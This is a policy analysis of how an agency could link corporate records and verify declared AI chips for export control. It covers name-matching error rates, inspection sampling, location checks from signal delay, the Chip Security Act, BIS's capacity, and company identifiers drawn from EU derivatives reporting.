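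*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions, a compiler of sanctions lists, uses on its own data. The matcher had 84.5% precision, 99.4% recall and 85.5% overall accuracy, which implies that about 77% of the test pairs were true matches and that the matcher wrongly accepted about 62% of the rest. These were presumably difficult pairs that already looked alike. If only one pair in 100 had been a true match, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 1.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, wrongly accepted fewer of the false pairs, about 37%.

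In banks' sanctions screening, more than 90% of alerts are typically false. The comparable figure in the cloud example is 96%, not 1%, because the 96% is also a share of alerts. A bank that screens millions of payments could have a false-alarm rate far below 1% and still spend most of its reviewers' time on innocent customers.

Language models may reduce that work considerably. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared these models with several spelling methods on 2,756 pairs of names and addresses, half of which were true matches. In one difficult case, the program should match "Havin Bank Limited" to "Havin Bank Ltd" but not to "Haven Banking Co." On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best spelling method and found 11% more of the true matches.

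If an agency achieved the same reduction, its 1,000 false alarms would fall to 80, which is still more than the 45 correct ones. It might not do that well, because Allen and Hatfield used another language model to invent the difficult pairs and took names from only ten countries, all of which use the Latin alphabet. But the models they tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

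Speed is a smaller problem for an agency than for a bank processing payments. The larger models took 0.45 seconds per pair, so comparing 100,000 customers with 50 developers one pair at a time would take 26 days. Allen and Hatfield almost halved the time without losing accuracy by sending only uncertain pairs to the language model. Their system automatically rejected pairs with a spelling score below 45 out of 100. That would be a poor rule for chip buyers because it would reject "Langchao" and "Inspur", two names for the same Chinese company, before the language model could compare them.

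An agency can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer customers. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 rent a large number of chips, and all 50 covered customers are among them, the same program would produce about 20 false alarms and a precision of about 70%. A second check would also help if it used different evidence, such as ownership filings, because another program that compared names would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 40 covered customers and 10 others from the original 100,000 would still be flagged after both checks.

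### What errors do to totals

Checking only large customers works badly when a group splits its purchases among several companies. Suppose three affiliates of one Chinese group each rent 300 H100 chips in the same Malaysian data centre. Each affiliate's chips provide about 4.7 million TPP, well below the 12 million TPP at which the American rule on remote access requires a licence. Together they provide about 14.2 million. If the operator links only two of the affiliates to the group, it will calculate a total of about 9.5 million and wrongly conclude that no licence is needed.

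A program that finds each link to the parent 90% of the time would find all three only 73% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. A program with the recall Gupta measured for names sharing a distinctive word would find all three about one time in eight. For names with nothing in common, the chance would be less than one in 10,000. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because a program is likely to find or miss affiliates with similar names together.

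False matches have the opposite effect. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at separate data centres, a program that treated the two data centres as one would calculate 12.7 million TPP and wrongly indicate that a licence is required. An agency can't rely on the two kinds of mistake to cancel out, because they affect different companies. Even if the national total were correct, the agency might investigate the wrong group.

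The size of the missed companies also matters. If one of 100 buyers owns half the chips, a program that misses only that buyer has 99% recall by number of buyers but 50% by number of chips. In Gupta's data, 1% of the links accounted for 77% of the money. The spelling method found 67.3% of the links in his test by number but only 60.1% by value. An agency should therefore calculate recall by TPP as well as by company.

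Reconstructing whole groups is harder still. Gupta's program reproduced only 16.6% of families exactly. Comparing every possible pair raised its F1 score for pairs from 32.2% to 39.4%, but lowered the share of families it got exactly right to 14.9%, because the additional false links merged more families. The fall is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that an agency interested in groups shouldn't choose a program by its score on pairs.

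### Estimating how many developers are missing

Matching errors also affect estimates of how many developers an agency hasn't found. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch are marked. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of companies.

Suppose a state register lists 40 developers, a separate list based on cloud providers' records has 60, and 30 developers are on both. The register contains half of the developers on the second list. If it also contains half of all developers, its 40 entries imply a total of 80:

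estimated total = 40 × 60 ÷ 30 = 80

The estimated total is about 80 developers. The two lists contain 70 different developers, so about 10 are on neither. Because the lists are short, chance alone makes the total uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 70 to 89.

Now suppose the program misses a fifth of the matches and finds only 24 developers on both lists. The estimate becomes 40 × 60 ÷ 24, or 100. The program also counts six developers twice, so the lists appear to contain 76 different developers, leaving 24 undiscovered. A recall of 80% has more than doubled the apparent number of undiscovered developers. Six false matches would instead raise the overlap to 36, reduce the estimate to 67 and make it seem that only about three were undiscovered.

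An agency that knows its recall can correct for missed matches. Dividing the 24 matches by the recall of 0.8 gives 30, which brings the estimate back to 80. The corrected figure is only as good as the recall estimate, and false matches need a separate correction.

Even perfect matching wouldn't make the method reliable if the same developers tend to be missing from both lists. New York's and Illinois's registers would be a bad pair, because a company that ignores one law will probably ignore the other. If another 20 developers in the example had hidden completely from both lists, the true total would be 100, but the calculation would still give 80. A register and a set of cloud records are a better pair, since a developer that doesn't register still needs computing power from somewhere. But a developer that uses its own chips would be missing from the cloud records too, so it's best to treat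 the result as a minimum.

### How an agency could measure its own errors

An agency can measure its precision fairly easily by having reviewers check a random sample of its links. If 380 of 400 links are correct, the estimated precision is 95%, and the true figure is probably between 92% and 97%. The reviewers shouldn't see the program's score before they decide, or they may defer to it.

Recall, the share of true links that the program finds, takes more work to estimate. Nearly all the pairs that a program rejects really are different companies, so a random sample of them would contain few missed matches or none. It is better for reviewers to pick companies at random and search every dataset thoroughly for each one's records. If they find 200 true links and the program had found 150 of them, its estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%.

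With both figures, the agency can estimate how many true links its files contain:

true links ≈ links made × precision ÷ recall

At 90% precision and 75% recall, 1,000 links imply about 1,200 true ones. This corrects the total without showing which links are wrong.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a large sample. If reviewers check 300 customers that aren't covered and the program flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below the 0.045% in the cloud example, they would have to check more than 6,000 without finding a false alarm. The agency could reduce the work by checking proportionally more large buyers and doubtful matches, then weighting the results to represent the whole file. It should also report separate figures for the kinds of records that are hard to match, such as Chinese names and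 subsidiaries that don't share a name with their parent.

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially about ownership. Gupta compared two versions of the same American supplier register and found that they listed substantially different parents for 18.5% of 248 companies. Some companies had changed hands between versions, and others had clearly recorded the wrong parent. Reviewers should therefore use a source that the program didn't use, and record the date each answer applies to.

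Language models could do some of the checking. OpenSanctions is experimenting with a system in which one model judges a proposed match and another looks for reasons to doubt the decision (OpenSanctions, *How LLMs are changing screening*, 2026). If they disagree, a person reviews the pair. Two models can make the same mistake about a company, so people should also check some of the pairs on which the models agree.

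*Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018) describes programs that improve by asking an expert about the most informative pairs. This works well for training a program when labelled data is scarce, but those pairs are unusually difficult, so they are a poor test of its accuracy. To measure accuracy, the agency needs a random sample that it never uses for training.

#### Companies that are hiding

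A random sample will mostly reveal honest mistakes, because few of the companies in it will be hiding anything. A nominee owner or false address that causes the program to miss a match may also fool a reviewer. An agency could therefore find 95% recall in its sample and still miss most of the companies that are trying to avoid detection.

Concealment therefore needs a separate test. This could use companies whose owners came to light through an investigation, and check whether the program would have found the link from records that existed before the investigation. Megaspeed's land-buying subsidiary, MSFusion, would be a good test case because the two names have nothing in common. Known cases are probably easier to detect than undiscovered ones, so the results would still overstate how well the program finds hidden owners.

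The agency could also ask a separate team to add records of invented companies to a copy of the data, using common tricks such as nominee directors and purchases split among affiliates. This would show which tricks defeat the program, but not how often real companies use them. Combining the results with the ordinary recall figure would require guessing how many companies are hiding, so it seems better to report the two separately.

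### When is a match good enough to act on?

The right threshold depends on what the agency plans to do. If a link has a probability *p* of being correct, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false match. Ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed match. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false match ÷ (cost of a false match + cost of a missed match)

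Suppose that writing to the wrong company wastes $200 of staff time and that missing a developer does $20,000 of harm. The agency should then write to a company whenever the probability that it is a developer is above about 1%. Even in the cloud example, where precision is 4.3%, the agency should write to all 1,045 flagged customers. The letters would cost about $209,000, or some $4,600 for each covered customer found.

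Blocking a shipment needs much stronger evidence. If wrongly stopping one costs $1 million and wrongly allowing one does $500,000 of harm, the agency should stop it only when the probability that the link is correct is above 67%. A link with a 40% probability would justify a letter but not a blocked shipment. All these costs are invented, and the harm from a missed developer is especially hard to put in dollars. But agencies make this trade-off whenever they choose a threshold, and writing the costs down at least lets other people challenge them.

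The rule also assumes that the program's probabilities are accurate, so that about 40% of the links it rates at 40% are correct. For names matched across languages, Dasanaike found that fuzzylink's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, mostly because they were too low. After he adjusted them using a small labelled sample, the average difference fell to one point. The agency could use its own random sample to make the same adjustment.

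### Letting companies contest a match

Any reasonable threshold will let some false matches through, and the company concerned can often prove the mistake faster than the agency could find it. Before imposing a penalty, the agency should tell the company which other company or group it has been matched to, and on what evidence. The company could reply with its registration number and ownership records. Someone who didn't make the original decision should then review the case by a fixed deadline, and the agency should send any correction to every other agency that received the match.

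Companies whose Chinese names look the same in Latin letters may face more false matches than others, and they could lose their chip supply if they are falsely linked to a restricted group.

The agency has good reasons to limit what it discloses. The evidence may include another company's confidential export filing, and early notice could give a company that really is hiding time to move its chips. The agency could withhold the filing but describe its relevant contents, or delay the notice while it secures the evidence. If it stops a shipment before giving notice, it should review the decision within days.

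Successful challenges would also help the agency improve its program, but they can't replace the random sample. A company has good reason to contest a link that brings it a penalty, but no reason to report one the agency missed. An agency that learned only from challenges would therefore find its false matches but not its missed ones, and would probably adjust its program to link too few records.

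## How can the records be checked against real chips and real use?

An agency could link every record to the right company and still be wrong about that company's chips. Suppose QML Compute, the Malaysian subsidiary of the fictional Quillmere group, declares 2,000 H100s in Johor. Officials can check that by going there and counting. Checking that the company has no other chips is much harder, because nobody can give the officials a list of places to look.

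The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections relied heavily on visits to known facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Baker and colleagues point out that undeclared AI computing could also happen at either known or unknown sites. The owner of a known data centre might leave a training run out of its reports, or a company might build a data centre and never report it. An audit of the known data centre's logs could reveal the missing training run, but it would not help inspectors find the unreported data centre.

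### Ten ways to check a declaration

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year. They judged the costs and effectiveness themselves and didn't test the methods. A "high" rating means even a well-funded, government-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade, while a "low" rating means a moderately resourced company could defeat it alone.

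| Method | Main cost | Access needed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Reading time, which language models could reduce | Documents only | Low |
| On-site inspection | Travel and skilled staff | Entry to the building | High |
| Video from fixed cameras | Installing secure cameras | Limited, mostly during installation | Medium |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Staff time on both sides | Limited, by video | Medium |
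| Random return of chips | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Limited; the owner sends chips out | High |
| Location check by signal delay | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | None to the building | High |
| Stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Staff time or a commercial screening service | Company information | Medium |
| Audits of KYC checks | Auditors and government reviewers | The exporter's customer files | Medium |
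| Comparing declared use with line of business | Auditors with local knowledge | Mostly public records | Low |
| Audits of cloud allocation | Providers' time, twice a year | Logs and bills | Medium |

BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could do many of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the exporter would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would probably need to repeat some of the audits itself.

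### Inspecting a data centre

Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, a map of its server racks, its delivery logs, a list of serial numbers and the names of the employees who will show them around. The inspectors pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the list. They photograph the equipment, recording the time and place, and report any differences to BIS.

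Inspectors who visit a site can spot some problems even without a good list of serial numbers. For example, they might find that a building has room for only 5,000 chips when the company bought 20,000 for it.

A 2026 US indictment alleges that people involved in chip smuggling used substitute equipment to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the company's representatives, look for tampering with labels, and test whether the equipment works. Inspectors could also switch on a chip and check its identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which a replica with a copied label wouldn't have. This takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and using the keys to confirm the result.

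Inspecting by video avoids travel, but inspectors can't touch the equipment, and a company could replace the live video with one generated by AI. Inspectors can make faking harder by choosing which rack an employee shows them or by giving the employee a new code to hold up to the camera. If the company has fixed cameras, each can be authenticated by its own key. Each should also be in view of another camera, which would record any tampering.

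### How many chips should inspectors check?

Inspectors don't need to check all 2,000 chips. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and they check *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the recorded chips are missing and inspectors check 59 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The same 59 checks would work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips, because the chance depends on the share of chips missing, not the total.

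At a large site, however, 5% is a lot of chips. Bloomberg counted roughly 136,000 chips in Megaspeed's shipments, and 5% of those would be 6,800. If they were H100s, that would be nine times as many as it takes to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in the US rule on remote access. It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, and inspectors would have to check about 540 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that that many were missing.

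The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every substitute. If they recognise only half, each check has a 2.5% chance of revealing a gap instead of 5%, and 59 checks have only about a 78% chance of finding one. Checking 119 chips would restore the 95% chance, but only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. A replica that passes a test once will probably pass it every time, and if so, improving the test would help more than checking more chips.

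The sample should also cover many servers, because H100s usually come in servers of eight and a smuggler is likely to remove whole servers. If inspectors opened eight servers and checked all 64 chips inside, they would have only a 34% chance of noticing that 5% of the servers were missing. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers would raise that chance to about 95%.

Checking records against a sample of chips doesn't work if the owner chooses the sample. Advance notice of inspections is also risky, because a company with two sites could move chips from one to the other before each visit. Inspectors could visit both sites on the same day, or compare the serial numbers they saw at each.

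### Asking for chips back

BIS could require owners to send in chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors to them. It would first have to create a registry, then pick serial numbers from it at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that the chips were genuine and return them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

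They argue that this would be a small burden because data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year, which would be nine a year for QML Compute. But the argument holds only if BIS asks each owner for very few chips. Asking QML Compute for 59 would add more than six times its normal number of replacements. A request for five a year would be easy to meet, but if 5% of the company's chips were missing, BIS would have only a 23% chance of finding out in the first year and a 72% chance over five years.

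The two-day deadline isn't a perfect safeguard either. A flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring a chip back in time. But the smuggler would have to take that particular chip out of a working server and get it through customs every time BIS asked.

### Finding a chip from the speed of its answers

To check where a chip is, a "landmark" server in a known place can send it a message and time the reply. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, so another machine can't answer for it. This method works better than GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that people can fake GPS signals, and that real ones often can't get through a data centre's walls.

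Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back,

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server at a known location in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. The owner can delay a reply by sending it on a detour, but a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is nearby in Malaysia. BIS could therefore require a fast reply and investigate chips that don't give one.

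If the checker assumes ordinary internet speeds, which are slower than the physical limit, a smuggler could fool the method by leasing a faster private fibre line to make a distant chip seem closer. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify the timings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see the theft of a chip's secret key as the main security problem, because another machine could then use the key to impersonate the chip.

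Even if no one cheats, the method can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to rule out China, but much of Singapore is within 20 miles of Johor Bahru, so the method might not show which side of the border QML Compute's chips were on.

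A chip can't respond if it is broken or sitting in a crate or warehouse. At the replacement rate above, about 450 of every 100,000 chips would fail each year. A missing response is therefore a reason to ask the owner for an explanation or to inspect the site. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

#### Nvidia's software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

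On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some non-US "neoclouds", cloud providers that specialise in AI computing, to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Bloomberg counted in Megaspeed's shipments alone. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

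Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. But it hasn't said when the new requirement starts, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to customers who refuse, though they might still buy its chips from resellers.

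#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by November the act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it. Eastland reported on 4 December that the act had won approval from the last committee chairman it needed to enter the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

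The Act's effect will depend on which methods the Commerce Department accepts. A 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee required each chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A draft the committee posted in June 2026 required officials to assess possible mechanisms and their costs, then recommend some. Eastland describes the latest version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Infobae reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. If sworn statements were enough, the law would mostly produce more declarations that still needed to be checked.

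The semiconductor industry's trade association objected in March that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that prototypes already work on H100s. It also says that trade groups want proof on a global scale before the law takes effect, but oppose the law that would lead to it. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's November announcement seriously weakens the argument that location checks are technically impossible, but it doesn't show how well the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

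Critics also compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips that the authorities could unlock. Any new way of contacting a chip remotely gives hackers something to attack, and foreign buyers may suspect that it does more than the seller admits. Software that only answers timing requests is a smaller risk than software that can inspect a customer's work or switch off a chip. The bill wouldn't let anyone disable diverted chips. But Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect, which would make these worries much more reasonable.

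The privacy objection is strongest against workload reporting. ITI, a technology trade group, warns in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that one version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could require companies to report what their chips are doing. A chip's rough location reveals far less, and regulators often know the data centre's address already. Congress could keep the location requirement and drop workload verification.

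The direct cost is small. Even $12.5 million a year for landmark servers would buy only about 280 to 420 chips at the $30,000 to $45,000 per chip used earlier. IAPS's earlier study *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Infobae, CSET found in September that signal-based checks were the cheapest option in the bill. Lost sales to customers who don't trust American chips could cost more, but nobody seems to have a good estimate.

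### Checking customers and what they do

A stricter KYC check starts with the customer's registration number, owners, directors, sites and intended use. The exporter compares these with government lists of restricted companies, usually through a commercial screening service, and confirms in a signed form that it has resolved any warning signs. This can stop a sale to a front company, but not a later resale. A screening service with old ownership data will also miss new front companies.

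An audit then checks that the exporter did this properly. Exporters would upload their KYC reports to a BIS website, which would compare them with licences and shipping records and flag any large customer without a report. The comparison with shipping records is important because an exporter may leave out a customer to avoid scrutiny. BIS staff would review the riskiest cases.

Auditors can also check whether a customer's business explains its order. They compare the customer's declaration with company registers, annual reports and other public records. This would have raised questions about the Indian drug company that sent AI servers to Russia. It would have been much less useful in Megaspeed's case, because a data centre business has an obvious reason to buy chips.

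#### Auditing a cloud provider

An audit of cloud allocation begins with the provider's logs and bills for each customer. The provider converts chip-hours into operations with the usual formula, adds up each customer's jobs, and checks that the total agrees with the hours it billed. If it can't measure how much of the chips' capacity was used, it can assume a standard figure or estimate one from their power use. The provider would report the results to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

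The auditor should also account for hours the provider didn't bill, because the provider may have used the chips itself. Suppose a data centre with 20,000 H100s had 72 million chip-hours available over five months, and the auditor has confirmed the use of 65 million. At 40% of peak speed, the other 7 million could have performed about 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly the EU's threshold but only a tenth of New York's. The total could be more than twice as high if the chips ran faster.

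Software can help identify what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who disguise their work. Splitting a training run between providers also makes it harder to recognise.

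An inspector could get stronger evidence by rerunning part of a declared job and checking whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart think this would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model or its training data. That trust would be hard to establish between rival governments, or with an AI company that considers its training methods a trade secret.

### How much can BIS check?

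The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It made 54 before granting a licence and the other 1,786 after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, not just chips. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications, or roughly 17 for every check.

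Officers based at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Kessler (2026) said in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. If these officials are the officers who did the checks, each did about 65 a year, which leaves little time to count chips at a large data centre.

The enforcement unit had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the unit's resources were still "spread thin" after Congress had provided more money. The unit has $122 million and 299 positions for 2026, and the administration has asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The 2027 positions would include 65 officials overseas, who could do about 4,200 checks a year at the present rate per official.

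BIS as a whole has also grown. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. BIS used much of the recent increase for controls on Russia and for a new office for technology supply chains. Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts its total budget at $235 million for 2026, with $450 million requested for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even the requested amount to close the gap, so they favour methods that exporters and auditors can carry out.

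The number of checks also affects deterrence. Peters said that the maximum fine under the main export-control law is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If BIS catches one large illegal sale in ten, the average fine across all such sales is at most 20% of a sale's value, which a smuggler's profit could easily exceed. The possibility of prison mainly deters people whom American courts can reach.

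### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

A large data centre is hard to hide completely. Satellite images can show its construction, its cooling equipment and the substation beside it, and infrared images can show its heat. Building permits may give the floor area, the number of backup generators and the planned power supply. The electricity company knows how much power the site uses. An official with all this information could be fairly confident that a building is a data centre and could estimate its size.

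The official still couldn't tell exactly how many AI chips were inside. Suppose the electricity meter shows a steady 30 megawatts. At about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that could be 20,700 H100s. It could also be 14,300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 2.1 kilowatts each, with about 57% more total processing performance. Or the building could contain only ordinary cloud servers or machines that mine cryptocurrency, and no AI chips.

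The range is wider without a meter. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images and permits suggest a building uses between 20 and 40 megawatts, and each AI chip needs between 1.4 and 2.1 kilowatts. The building could then contain between 9,500 and 28,600 chips. Permits can also mislead, because developers often ask for more power than they need at first. Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training, so officials don't know how many false alarms to expect.

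Power data is more reliable for showing that chips are absent than that they are present. If a company declares 20,000 H100s at a site with a 10-megawatt connection, it can't be running them all at full speed, because they would need about 29 megawatts. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules could allow this comparison.

Small sites are much harder to find. The 758 H100s that exceed the American export threshold need only about 1.1 megawatts, roughly as much as 900 American homes, and would fit in part of an ordinary office or warehouse. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts. A developer could also spread a much larger training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 5,000 chips that might contribute to such a run, and 5,000 H100s would need only about 7 megawatts.

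For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images only as a supplement. They give more weight to whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with employees, which governments could use without waiting for new technology. Building and running a secret data centre takes many people, any of whom might report it. The likelihood of a report depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

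Tracking chips would also make power data more useful. If sellers had shipped 50,000 H100s to a country and inspectors could account for only 40,000, the other 10,000 would need about 14 megawatts to run there, perhaps at several sites. Inspectors could start looking for them in the electricity companies' records.

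## Would a shared identifier or a chip registry solve the problem?

Officials have trouble following Quillmere's chips partly because the records have no shared identifier for the company or the chips. If every filing included a company code, an official would know that QML Compute and "Q.M.L. Computing" are the same buyer. If every chip had an entry in a registry, the official could also see whether QML Compute still holds the chips it bought. A government could adopt either measure without the other.

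### A company code in every filing

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is the obvious candidate for a shared identifier. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had thousands of subsidiaries, and regulators struggled to work out which owed money to whom. The G20 governments backed the LEI as a worldwide company code in 2011, and a non-profit foundation, GLEIF, has overseen it since 2014. A company buys its code from one of several competing issuers, usually for less than $100 a year, and the issuer checks the company's name and address against official records.

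The first four of an LEI's 20 characters identify the issuer, the next 14 identify the company, and the last two are check digits. To test a code, a program replaces each letter with a number (10 for A, up to 35 for Z) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. Only about one random string in 97 would pass, so a customs website could reject most mistyped codes while the exporter was still filling in the form. The code doesn't include the company's country or owners, so it doesn't have to change when they do.

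Companies had 3.1 million active legal entity identifiers (LEIs) at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). About 335,000 were American, whereas the US Treasury once expected some 32 million companies to file ownership reports. Banks and investment funds usually have an LEI because financial rules require one. A small company set up to hold chips may well not have one, unless the government requires an LEI from anyone who buys or rents a large number of chips.

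Companies are supposed to renew their LEIs every year so that the issuer can recheck their details, but only 62% of the codes were up to date. China had the highest non-renewal rate, at 97.8%, and Thailand was among the five highest, at 65.6%. A lapsed code is still useful for linking filings, because it identifies the same company and its record normally includes the company's number in its home register. But the address and parent company listed in the record may not have been checked for years.

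#### What the code leaves open

GLEIF has collected information on parent companies since 2017. It defines a parent as a company that includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. Only 4% of companies with an LEI report a direct parent that also has one, while another 4% have a parent without an LEI, 3% keep the information private, and 89% say they have no parent under this definition. Many of the "no parent" answers are surely correct, because the definition doesn't count individual people as parents. Where both companies have LEIs, issuers have fully confirmed about half of the links from other documents. For most of the rest, they have only the company's own statement.

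Even so, the parent data could help a lot with Northlight, the Quillmere subsidiary that no name-matching program could link to the group. If the cloud account included Northlight's LEI, and Northlight had truthfully reported Quillmere Holdings as its parent, an official could find the link in seconds.

The code would have been much less useful for finding out who controlled Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Malaysian chip dispute. It would have let officials find the group's shipments without searching under each company's name. But Megaspeed's parent record would presumably have listed Swiftdata, the Singapore company that owns its shares, and officials could already get that from the Singapore register. The record wouldn't have shown Alibaba's claim on the assets of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because Alibaba is a lender and not a parent company.

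New York's AI office and BIS could add an LEI field to their forms fairly easily. Customs forms take longer to change, though US Customs and Border Protection has been testing the LEI and two commercial codes on import filings since December 2022.

### Lessons from European derivatives reporting

European financial regulators have already tried something close to this on a large scale. Since February 2014, an EU law called EMIR has required companies in the EU to report their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. If both parties are in the EU, each must generally ensure that its own side is reported. The reports go to private firms called trade repositories, which pass them to the authorities. In 2025, 184,000 companies and funds reported 13.8 billion events, according to the *2025 Report on Quality and Use of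 Data* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

TRAction's *Pairing and matching under EMIR Refit* (2025) explains how the repositories compare the reports. Each trade has its own transaction code. A repository pairs two reports if they have the same transaction code and the same two parties in opposite positions. It then checks whether the details match. The product codes must be identical, for example, but the prices can differ slightly.

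In February 2019, five years after reporting began, A-Team Insight put the average pairing rate at 86% and the matching rate at only 40%, even though having codes for both the companies and the trade should have made pairing easy. *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* describes how Risk.net obtained the matching figure through a freedom of information request.

The 40% looks worse than it is. A-Team Insight notes that 47 important fields had to match. If each field agreed 98% of the time and the errors were independent, all 47 would agree in only 39% of trades. With six fields and the same error rate, all six would agree 89% of the time, which is a good reason to keep a form for chip sales short.

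Pairing has improved since the EU introduced a standard file format and stricter checks in April 2024. The share of open trades without a matching transaction code from both sides fell from 33.9% in May to 20.5% in December of that year, according to Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* (2025). By the end of 2025, ESMA put unpaired reports at about 10–12%. In a similar scheme for securities lending, mismatches in loan and collateral details are still common.

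#### Why the reports don't pair

*A small step for EMIR, a giant leap for transparency*, by Agostoni, Calabrese and colleagues, describes three main causes of unpaired trades. One party may enter a valid LEI for its counterparty that differs from the one the counterparty uses for itself, report that a trade has ended while the counterparty leaves it open, or not report at all. The paper counts around 2 million trades that were unpaired without a legitimate reason.

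The wrong-LEI problem could easily recur with chips. Suppose Larkfell, the server builder, reports a delivery to QML Compute, but Quillmere's head office files the receipt under the LEI of Quillmere Holdings. Both LEIs would pass the check-digit test, but the two reports wouldn't match.

Reporting through someone else causes more errors. Counterparties reported about 15% of open trades, and outside firms reported over 40%. Sometimes a company and the firm it hired both reported the same trade to different repositories, which left about 13,000 trades in the data twice. The same duplication could easily happen if a server builder and its freight forwarder both reported a chip sale.

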